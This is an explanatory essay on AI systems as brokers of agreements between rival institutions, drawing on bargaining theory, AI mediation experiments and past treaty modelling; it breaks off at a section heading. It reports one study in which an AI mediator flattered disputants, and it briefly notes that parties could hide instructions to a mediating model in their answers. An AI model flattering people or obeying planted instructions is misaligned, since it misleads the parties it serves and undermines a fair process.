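# AI as a broker of agreements between institutions: how it could help rivals cooperate, and when it could concentrate power

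## Why institutions fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all

Institutions (states, companies, AI labs and international bodies) often make agreements to limit weapons, share research or set safety standards. But they also miss many agreements that would have left every party better off, and they break others after signing. Economists and political scientists have studied why for decades. Now that AI systems can negotiate, draft contracts and search records, researchers have proposed using them to mediate, negotiate for one side, check compliance and carry out agreed terms. Whether this helps depends on what prevented the agreement. For example, making negotiation easier does little for two parties who each expect the other to cheat.

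The AI industry offered an example in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Two months later the head of Anthropic, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within a nine-hour span. The rivals had now publicly said that they would prefer to slow down together. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that any of them could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition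 from President Trump stood in the way of a joint slowdown.

Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's, without waiting for other companies to do the same. But he left limits on the rate of progress to coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. According to *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, a company that holds a release back three months for safety checks, while a rival ships its next model a week later, loses developers, business customers and the confidence of investors. Anthropic had made a similar point about a pause by one lab, saying "It would change who the front-runner is" (quoted from a news report in Downes (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay).

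### Two games that look alike

In a simplified version of the case, two labs, A and B, each choose to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters much. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival institutions, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so they both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* from slowing and 3*q* + 1 from racing, so A would race even if it were certain that B would slow.

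Now suppose that beating a cautious rival is worth less than it first seemed, because the winner still has to live with a hastily built system.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this game the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here A wants to slow if B slows and to race if B races. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from slowing and *q* + 2 from racing, so it slows when *q* is above two thirds. Each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a convincing announcement might be enough to get both to slow. Nobody has to police the agreement, because a lab that races while the other slows hurts itself. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* notes that in coordination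 games generally, an agreement mostly enforces itself once the players have reached it.

Escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. Repeated dealings can sometimes do this, because a party that cheats loses future cooperation. But repetition doesn't help when a betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

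The evidence is mixed on whether the labs are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary, which would help players in a stag hunt cooperate. Amodei, too, argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. But he also described the embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and two labs in a pure stag hunt would have little use for verification. The people running the labs probably don't know whether their rivals see the situation as a stag hunt, and that uncertainty gives them a reason to race.

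### The bargaining range

Both tables offer only two choices, while real negotiators can bargain over terms. The standard account of why bargaining fails is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon's puzzle is why two sides fight when both know beforehand that they will lose lives and money. They could avoid those losses by agreeing at the start to whatever settlement the war would produce. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides didn't find a deal that each preferred to fighting, not just that a leader expected to gain from it.

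Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100 points. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 points whoever wins. A's expected gain from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 points, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A will therefore refuse any split that gives it less than 50, and B will refuse any split that gives A more than 70, because that would leave B with less than 30. Both do better than fighting if they agree on a split that gives A between 50 and 70. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of terms that every party prefers to no agreement.

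In general, with the prize set at 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c*'s are each side's costs of fighting. Its width is the sum of the two costs (here 20 points), which is what the parties save by not fighting. The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like.

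The model applies imperfectly to a race between labs, because a technology race has no single moment that corresponds to a battle. Fearon's *c* also includes only a party's own losses, whereas much of the harm from a badly built AI system would fall on outsiders, the people and institutions that an agreement affects but that have no part in it. Two labs that ignore this harm will see a narrower bargaining range than they would if they counted it.

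The parties still have to agree on a point within the range. A would like to get 70, and B would like A to get 50. One negotiator may think it fair to share the savings equally, which gives A 60. The other may think a fair deal is one as close as possible to half the prize, which gives A 50. If both have committed to rejecting offers they consider unfair, they fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that more intelligence doesn't remove this difficulty, because two very capable AI systems could still disagree about what counts as an acceptable deal and would have to bargain over that too.

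### Private information

Suppose now that A doesn't know how much B would lose from a fight. B may be tough and lose 10, as before, or it may be weaker than it looks and lose 30. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak. A tough B accepts any split that gives A up to 70, and a weak B accepts any that gives A up to 90. If A asks for 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A asks for 90, it has a 60% chance of getting 90 and a 40% chance of a fight, which is worth 50 to A, so it gets 74 on average. A therefore asks for 90 and risks a fight, even though either kind of B would have accepted 70, which A also prefers to fighting.

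A cannot simply ask whether B is tough, because a weak B would say that it is. This is a problem of private information, which is what one party knows about its own strength, costs or aims and has reason to misreport. Fearon shows that if A softened its demand in response to some announcement, every kind of B would make that announcement, and A would learn nothing from it. Costly acts, such as mobilising troops, do give A information, because a weaker state would avoid the risk, so convincing signals tend to be dangerous.

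A sincere warning can sound just like a bluff, as Russia's did in July 1914. On 18 July the German state secretary, Jagow, expecting Russia to bluff, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew how good its army had become, but Russia had no reason to believe a boast about it, and Japan could not back up the claim by revealing its plan of attack without ruining the plan. Such confidence can eliminate the bargaining range. In the 100-point example, suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.6 and B believes its own is 0.7. A then holds out for 50 points and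 B for 60, so no split of the 100 points satisfies both.

AI labs have a lot of private information, including how good their unreleased models are. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems and stresses how hard AI capabilities are to measure. Two labs or two governments face the same difficulty, and either party may be unable to describe its own strength accurately even if it wants to.

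The model may not explain why a particular conflict happened. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and he likens explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Similarly, in the example above, A makes the same demand every time, and peace or conflict depends on which B it happens to face.

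### Promises that nobody can rely on

Institutions can fail to agree even when they keep no secrets from each other. One reason is a commitment problem, in which one party will later have reason to break the deal and the others know it.

Suppose that attacking first gives an advantage in the 100-point contest. A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B attacks. After the costs of fighting, a surprise attack is worth 65 points to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, so no split of 100 points can give both sides as much as they would expect from attacking first. A peaceful split could leave both better off than a fight in which neither has the advantage of surprise, but the temptation to attack first would undermine it. In Fearon's terms, self-enforcing peace becomes impossible when the gain in the probability of winning from attacking first (0.30 here) exceeds the combined costs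 of fighting (0.20). He doubts that this extreme case is common, and notes that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason that one side would always want to attack. More often, a first-mover advantage narrows the range of agreements both sides would accept and makes the other obstacles harder to overcome.

If two AI labs promise to slow down, one could break the agreement with a secret training run, much as a state might launch a surprise attack. By the time anyone noticed, that lab could have a lead that no penalty could undo. A similar problem arises when one party expects to grow much stronger, because it can't easily make a credible promise not to use that strength later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

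### Stakes that don't divide

Rivals may fail to agree when what they both want seems impossible to divide. Fearon mentions the dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. He accepts indivisible stakes as a logical explanation of conflict but doesn't find it very convincing, because negotiators can usually add money, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. For two AI labs, the indivisible prize might be being first to develop some decisive capability, though in principle the second lab could take a share of the profits instead.

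Powell argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. Suppose A and B settle the 100 points by a draw that A wins with probability 0.6. Before the draw, it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to fighting. But if B loses, it holds nothing, and a fight is still worth 30. B therefore has reason to agree to the draw and then refuse the result if it loses. A bargain was available, but the parties had no way to make the loser accept it.

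### When agreement costs more than it saves

A more ordinary obstacle is transaction costs, the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating terms, and then monitoring and enforcing the deal. The economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) made them central to the question of when private bargaining can deal with harm that one party does to another. If these costs are low enough and everyone's rights are clear, the parties can bargain their way to the best joint outcome without a government. If the costs exceed the gains, they won't make a deal. In the example, peace saves A and B 20 points between them, so if lawyers, inspectors and months of talks cost 25, they lose less by fighting.

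The clearest hope for AI is that it could lower the cost of reaching agreements. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) sketches a market for creative work in which AI agents find one another, settle a price within preset terms and control access to the material, so that transaction costs "plummet". It also warns that the agents could cause new market failures. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) uses economists' phrase "Coasean Singularity" for a world where such agents make tailored agreements cheap, and tests whether self-interested agents will cooperate when given contracts to negotiate. Some costs would return in another form. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) adds model error, protocol failure and gaps in auditing to the older costs of search, bargaining and enforcement.

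Easier bargaining can't fix every failure to cooperate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) studies firms that automate more than is good for them as a group, because each firm's decision harms the others through the product market. Even if those firms could negotiate with no transaction costs, each would still do better by automating, whatever the others did. The obstacle, in the paper's words, is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs". This is the situation in the first of the two tables above, and faster negotiation doesn't change the numbers in that table.

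### What a capability gain could change

People who expect AI to help usually have in mind a capability gain, a marked rise in what AI systems can do. The phrase "after capability gains" can be read in two ways that lead to different conclusions.

On the first reading, all parties get the better tools. A's chance of winning stays at 0.6, and both sides may more easily see the range of possible agreements, from 50 to 70. But if the same tools cut each side's cost of fighting from 10 to 2, the range shrinks to between 58 and 62, and a small misjudgment is enough to miss it.

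On the second reading, one party has pulled ahead. If A's chance rises to 0.9 and the costs return to 10, the range runs from 80 to 100. It is as wide as before, so agreement is just as possible, but the most B can get has fallen from 50 to 20. In the simple model that the Center on Long-Term Risk uses, developers are close to certain to coordinate only when one is clearly ahead and the other adapts to it. The article adds that a developer that far ahead might have a decisive advantage anyway.

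The AI labs' own dispute over slowing development follows this pattern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was proposing to slow a race his own company was winning, and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. In November, Amodei (2026) conceded "a real tension" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but its lead also speeds up the field.

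The table pairs each obstacle with an AI function that people have proposed for it. The matches are approximate because one function can bear on several obstacles. A mediator, for example, still has to get honest answers from the parties. The commitment problem has two rows because detecting a breach and preventing one are separate tasks.

| Obstacle | Proposed AI function | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
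| Private information | AI mediator, a system that serves all parties | Hears each party in private and proposes terms |
| Transaction costs | AI delegate, a system that acts for one party | Searches, bargains and drafts at low cost |
| Commitment problem: a party could cheat unseen | Confidential verification | Checks that a party keeps its promise without revealing its secrets to the others |
| Commitment problem: a party will later want to break the deal | Commitment device, such as AI agents that refuse orders in breach of a named treaty | Makes the promise hard to go back on |
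| Indivisible stakes, or a deal that leaves one party short | Mutual assistance | Adds money, safety methods, warnings or access, so that cooperation pays for everyone |

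## AI mediators that hear each side in private and propose terms

In September 1978 the leaders of Egypt and Israel spent thirteen days at Camp David, the US president's retreat, and for most of that time they rarely negotiated face to face. American mediators listened to each delegation separately, wrote a nonbinding draft agreement, and asked both sides what was wrong with it, then revised it and asked again. Roger Fisher and William Ury, whose handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981) made the method well known, count about 23 drafts before President Carter had a text he was ready to recommend, which both leaders accepted.

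Negotiators call this the single-text procedure. The mediator writes the only draft, and each delegation just criticises it until the end, when it can see the whole deal and decide whether to accept. If each side brought its own text, every change would look like a concession, and people don't like to concede before they know what they will get in return.

AI mediators follow nearly the same steps as human mediators. Their main advantage is capacity. A human team can shuttle between two delegations, or perhaps ten, but a language model can interview hundreds of people in the same hour and produce the next draft in seconds.

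### From private interview to draft

Suppose two AI labs, A and B, want a joint rule on testing new models before release. A wants a longer wait before release and doesn't want outside inspectors to see source code. B wants a shorter wait and would let inspectors see the code.

The mediator begins with private interviews. A explains that it is worried about a training method leaking, not about what inspectors might find. B explains that it has promised customers a launch date. The mediator uses these answers to build a map of interests, which records why each side wants what it asks for and how much it cares. Suppose each lab divides 100 points between the two issues. A puts 70 on inspection and 30 on the waiting time, while B puts 20 and 80. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If A gets its way on inspection and B on the waiting time, A gets 70 and B gets 80.

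That trade becomes the first draft. B then objects that without inspectors it can't tell whether A ran the tests at all, so the mediator revises the draft to let inspectors see the test records but not the training code. A criticises that version, and the mediator keeps revising until both accept or one gives up.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains two such designs. The first, "fast facilitation", helps groups of 3 to 300 people make a decision together. The system talks briefly with each person in private, maps where they agree and disagree, works out whose input is most likely to change that map, and circulates a summary with suggested next steps. People approve or complain, and the system tries again. In the second, automated negotiation, a neutral mediator run by a third party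 that everyone trusts takes confidential information from each side, or from AI delegates that bargain for it. The mediator then searches for deals that every side would approve of, without revealing one side's secrets to another.

Forethought expects such a system to find complicated bargains in minutes and to use facts that are now too sensitive for anyone to raise in a negotiation. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet provide the security a high-stakes negotiation would need, and that participants might lie or hide instructions to the model in their answers. Even the facilitation tool, the easier of the two, would still have to prove better than ordinary ways of running a meeting. Forethought proposes early trials on questions like where to set the office thermostat.

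### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large test of an AI in this role. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, named its system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK.

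Participants worked in groups, usually of five. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many candidate "group statements", and a second model predicted, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the participants the winning statements. They ranked these themselves and wrote private criticisms of the top one, and the system produced a revised set. A round took about 15 minutes.

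To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and gave them some training and a cash bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. This comparison left out the criticism stage. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time.

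The groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among another 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so the mediation seems to have had an effect that exchanging views did not. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the effect comes from hearing people privately and writing them a common text, and that it may not require an AI.

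The criticism stage gave minority opinions more weight. People holding the minority view made up 29% of divided groups, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After criticism the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the people who disliked the first draft had the most to say about it. The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They found some evidence that groups' views moved in the same direction on five of nine questions, but views on Brexit did not move.

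Most of the later work on the Habermas Machine concerns scale. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a system rewarded for endorsement might give a large crowd short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in two stages, so that people can check the result at every level. *Habermolt* (2026) hands the participants' side of the discussion to AI representatives, because however fast the mediator is, people still need time to read, write and come back.

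*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a further objection, one of principle, from the critic Volpe. In Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that discussion should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the kind of deliberation it is named after. This matters less for two states trying to end a dispute, since they want an agreement and can reject a bad one.

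### Opinion groups and institutions

Tessler and colleagues mention contract negotiation and conflict resolution as possible uses for the system, but the experiment only partly supports this. Participants who endorsed a statement about the voting age gave nothing up, and nobody had to carry the statement out. A group statement can also record that people still disagree. That is fine for a discussion, but a treaty that records disagreement on its main point leaves the dispute to be settled later.

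Participants also had little reason to lie. Someone might exaggerate to pull the group statement their way, and the 2024 paper lists this among the known faults of ordinary deliberation. The machine's use of rankings helps a little, because a person can rank a statement last but can't give that ranking more weight by exaggerating their opposition. But a lab asked how long a delay it could survive has a financial reason to lie.

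A diplomat who is persuaded in a private session still needs the agreement of a cabinet or parliament that hasn't been through the process. The Habermas Machine also kept its participants apart, so they had no chance to build the trust that may matter when implementing a deal. Tessler and colleagues raise this second problem in their 2026 paper and treat it as an open empirical question.

### Tests with conflicting interests

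Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, came closer to real bargaining by having 164 people play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, each side had posted a nasty review of the other, and both could demand apologies. Sellers divided 100 points among these issues to show how much they cared about each, and earned a bonus for getting what they had prioritized. Some had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none.

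The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were often specific, such as a full refund if the buyer returns the jersey and pays the postage. Sellers' negative emotions fell after its messages. It also seemed to raise the two sides' combined points when their priorities differed most, which gave them more to gain from a trade, but this result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

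It is much less clear whether AI mediation helped people reach a deal at all. Talks broke down in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.53). An AI also played every buyer, so no dispute was between two humans.

The most important detail for institutions is that Hale and Gratch gave the mediators both sides' stated priorities, so the mediators never had to get honest answers from either side. The sellers may not even have known their own priorities, which had a correlation of only 0.58 before and after the dispute.

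Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested only the interview stage. They prepared 38 students for a dispute between roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI system for about ten minutes and eighteen to a professional mediator. The AI system used separate modules to predict what the student wanted, hold the conversation, check each reply before sending it, and write a report for a human mediator. It inferred the students' preferences with 36% less error than the professionals did. Trust in the mediator rose about equally in both groups.

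But the AI flattered people. About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. That is a bad sign for mediation, where the interview should loosen people's positions. A mediator that privately tells both sides they are being reasonable could leave them further apart. Bergen and Kraus reduced affirmation to 17% in a second study by rewriting the AI's instructions, so at least the flattery looks fixable.

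Researchers can also study AI mediation without human subjects, as in the benchmark *SoCRATES* (2026), where AI agents play the disputants as well as the mediator. This makes it easy to test many kinds of conflict, but simulated parties have nothing to lose, and it's hard to know whether they refuse to concede or bluff as real ones would.

### Trials with diplomats and peacebuilders

The most serious field trial took place during a war, from April to July 2024. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes this work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from civil society. Each group first met separately: Israeli Jews, then Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, then Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each named its red lines, including things it would not accept from the other side and things it would not do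 itself. These often matched across groups. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza listed calls for forced displacement as unacceptable, and Israeli Jews had already said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared these results between the groups before the joint round.

In that round, about 120 people wrote statements and voted on them. The software scored each statement by its approval in the group that liked it least. A hypothetical statement with 95% support in two groups and 40% in the third would score 40 and lose to one with 70% support in all three. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one. A language model then condensed the best statements, people from each side reviewed the wording, and everyone voted on the final text, with no AI involved in the count. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% support in every group.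 The top demand was "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages."

It's impressive that they got this far in 2024, but they worked for peace for a living, and none of them could order a ceasefire or release a hostage. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, and it had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the AI contributed.

Diplomats have tried similar tools in a less adversarial setting. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes a July 2025 session in Bonn where climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI to set out priorities and look for shared ground. In feedback afterwards, 91% said they had discovered something they would otherwise have missed, and the reported time spent on coordination fell by 60%. The founders of the company that supplied the tool wrote the article,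 and it reports no agreement from the session. African countries also often negotiate as a bloc in climate talks, so the session mostly tested whether AI could help allies prepare. A harder test would put them in the same system as the countries they want money from.

No published trial has had an AI mediate between governments with opposed interests and produce a binding deal. Officials do use AI in such conflicts, but to help their own side. In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's envoy, said he had asked AI how to make a peace deal with Ukraine better reflect Russia's position, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди з Україною* (2026).

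General-purpose chatbots don't look ready to mediate either. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on peace negotiations, asked six of them for advice on real situations in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. In its first study, IFIT faulted them for skipping checks that any human mediator would consider essential. A year later, IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reported that their average score had risen from 26.7 to 37.1 out of 100, but none had reached the pass mark of 50. Giving advice from a single prompt is a different task from running a mediation, though, and a purpose-built system might do far better.

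Mediators mostly want AI to assist them. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *AI and the Future of Mediation*, report on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technologists, who worried most about trust, confidentiality and the risk that a system would misrepresent what a party had said. The paper recommends keeping human mediators in control and starting with a narrow pilot that simulates scenarios. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation*, notes from a 2025 retreat, likewise advises starting with low-stakes uses and moving to high-stakes ones as the tools gain support.

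### The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

Better models will probably fix the flattery and the poor advice, but the parties will still have reasons to lie. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even in a very simple negotiation, no mediator can find every deal that would benefit both sides.

In their model, a seller has one thing that a buyer might want. For example, the seller could be a lab that can delay a release, and the buyer a rival willing to give something for the delay. Each side knows what the thing is worth to itself but not to the other. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale benefits both sides whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.

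The mediator could simply ask both sides for their true values, propose a sale whenever the buyer's is higher, and set the price halfway between. But this gives the buyer a reason to lie. If a buyer's true value is 0.9 and the seller answers honestly, reporting a value *r* earns the buyer an average profit of 0.9*r* − 0.75*r*². That is 0.2025 for an honest report of 0.9 and 0.27 for a report of 0.6. The lower report loses the sale whenever the seller's value is between 0.6 and 0.9, but the buyer pays less in the sales that remain. The seller has the same reason to overstate its value. If both lie, they miss deals that would have helped them both.

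The mediator can do better by proposing fewer sales. The best possible rule is to propose a sale only when the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, at a price equal to a third of the sum of the two reports plus 1/6. Each side then does best by reporting honestly if the other does, because the sales lost by lying would outweigh any improvement in the price. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.4, they trade at about 0.57. If the seller's value is 0.6 instead, they don't trade, although both would have gained from any price between 0.6 and 0.8.

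To see what this costs, let *g* be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. Larger gaps are rarer, and the density of *g* between 0 and 1 is 1 − *g*. If every worthwhile sale happened, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6.

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64. The ratio of the two is 27/32, so the best mediator captures about 84% of the possible gains. It misses 7/16 of the deals, or about 44%, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

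This rule requires the mediator to withhold some deals that would help both sides. If the buyer reports 0.8 and the seller reports 0.6, for example, the mediator must not propose a sale, even though both would gain from it. If it proposes the sale anyway, the parties will learn to expect this and go back to shading their reports. An AI trained to be as helpful as possible might be especially likely to break this rule.

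Even a much more intelligent mediator couldn't get round the theorem by asking cleverer questions. The proof covers every procedure, with any number of rounds and drafts, because a buyer with a value of 0.9 can always behave exactly as a buyer with a value of 0.6 would. Forethought accepts this point and says a realistic aim is to make lying rarely worthwhile, or to make it hard for a party to tell when lying would help it. An AI might be able to infer a party's true value from how it talks, as Bergen and Kraus's system inferred students' preferences. But those students weren't trying to hide anything. An institution that wanted to hide its value could send only short written answers, or have its own AI write them.

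### Which assumptions could change

The theorem does depend on its assumptions, and AI could affect some of them.

The most important obstacle is that nobody can check what the parties say. Suppose an AI could inspect the seller's records and confirm what the item is worth to the seller without revealing anything else. The mediator could then set the price at that value and let the buyer decide, so checking one side would be enough for every worthwhile sale to go ahead. But the side that is checked would make no profit, because the price would equal what the item is worth to it. If the AI can check both sides, the mediator can split the gain between them. A party might therefore agree to disclose a fact only if the other does the same.

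An AI mediator could check records to confirm how many chips a lab owns or what its contracts say. But many private facts are not in any records, such as how much the lab's board fears falling behind, and the board itself may not know.

The theorem also assumes that the two ranges of possible values overlap. If good public analysis showed that a delay was worth at least 0.6 to the buyer and cost the seller at most 0.5, a fixed price of 0.55 would always benefit both sides, and neither would gain by lying. AI forecasting could help by narrowing the range of values each side might plausibly claim.

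Real institutions usually bargain over many issues at once, which also helps. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that when parties face many separate decisions of the same kind, a mediator can limit how often each may claim to care a great deal. A lab that can call only ten of a hundred clauses vital does best to choose the ten that matter most to it. The losses from lying shrink as the number of decisions grows, so an AI's ability to handle hundreds of clauses would be an advantage, provided the issues are separate.

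Outside money is another way around the problem. The mediator could charge the buyer only the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's full value, and both would then tell the truth. But someone would have to cover the difference, which in this example averages 1/6, as much as the whole gain from trade. The United States had money to offer when it mediated at Camp David, and it agreed to help build new airbases in Israel to replace those Israel was giving up in the Sinai. An AI mediator could offer that kind of help only with a government behind it, and the parties will then ask whether it serves that government's interests.

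Finally, the parties have to want mediation. In the earlier 100-point dispute, where B might be tough or weak, a mediator could propose a peaceful split that gives A 70, but A has no reason to accept because it expects 74 from gambling on a higher demand. If A could check which kind of B it faced, it would demand 90 from a weak B and 70 from a tough one. It would average 82 and never have to fight, and neither kind of B would be worse off than if A had gambled.

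## Two treaties negotiated with the help of a shared computer model

A mediator that can't get honest answers from the parties can sometimes work out the facts from public information. Diplomats used computers for this decades before language models existed. In the late 1970s, delegates to the UN conference on the law of the sea used a model of seabed mining from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help settle a dispute about fees. In the early 1990s, European governments used a model of acid rain to work out how far each should cut its sulphur emissions. Both programs were sets of equations that experts from any country could read, and unlike today's AI mediators, they couldn't hold a conversation.

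### What a mining company could afford to pay

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper and cobalt lie on parts of the deep ocean floor that belong to no country. In the 1970s developing countries wanted an international public company to do all the mining there, while industrial countries wanted their own companies to do it. *The Billion Dollar Decision* (Ratiner and Wright, 1978) describes the compromise, a "parallel system" in which both kinds of company would mine. Private companies would have to pay a new body, the International Seabed Authority, and the delegates negotiating the treaty couldn't agree on how much.

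Fisher and Ury report in *Getting to Yes* that India, speaking for the developing countries, asked for an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted none.

A team at MIT under J. D. Nyhart, a professor of management and ocean engineering, had already modelled a typical mine. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) describes how the user set almost 200 variables, such as water depth and distance to port, and the program calculated the cost of the ships, pipes and refinery, then the cash flow for each year. In the standard case, a company spent $560 million before it earned anything, then took in $258 million a year against running costs of about $100 million, a return of 18% a year.

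Whether 18% is enough depends on the return a company needs to justify the risk. The middle column below gives Doelling's figures for what the project is worth at the start. The last column subtracts a $60 million upfront fee, ignoring any tax relief.

| Yearly return the company requires | Value with no fee | Value with a $60 million fee |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $349 million | $289 million |
| 12% | $145 million | $85 million |
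| 16% | $36 million | −$24 million |
| 20% | −$24 million | −$84 million |

A company that needed a 16% return would mine without the fee but not with it, so India's proposal might have raised nothing. But a company content with 12% could pay the whole fee and still make a good profit. According to Fisher and Ury, both delegations changed their positions. The Indian delegate saw the effect of charging companies five years before they had any revenue. The Americans, who had got most of their information from mining companies, learned that some initial fee was affordable.

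The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set an application fee of $500,000 and a charge of $1 million a year until production began. After that, a company could choose to pay either 5% of the value of its metals, rising to 12% after ten years, or a smaller royalty plus 35% to 70% of its mining profits. The profit share depended on how well the mine did and whether the company had recovered its costs.

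The profit share suited two sides who disagreed about how rich the mines would be. Suppose companies think a mine has a 20% chance of being rich, and developing countries think it has an 80% chance. A flat charge of $20 million a year has the same expected value for both. If the charge is instead $5 million for a poor mine and $35 million for a rich one, the companies expect to pay 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 35 = $11 million, and the developing countries expect to receive 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 35 = $29 million. The differing forecasts widen the range of deals both sides would accept, although they can eliminate that range when both sides expect to win a war. James Sebenius, who served on the US delegation, includes dovetailing forecasts in this way among the uses of models in *The computer as mediator* (1981).

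### Why delegates believed an American model

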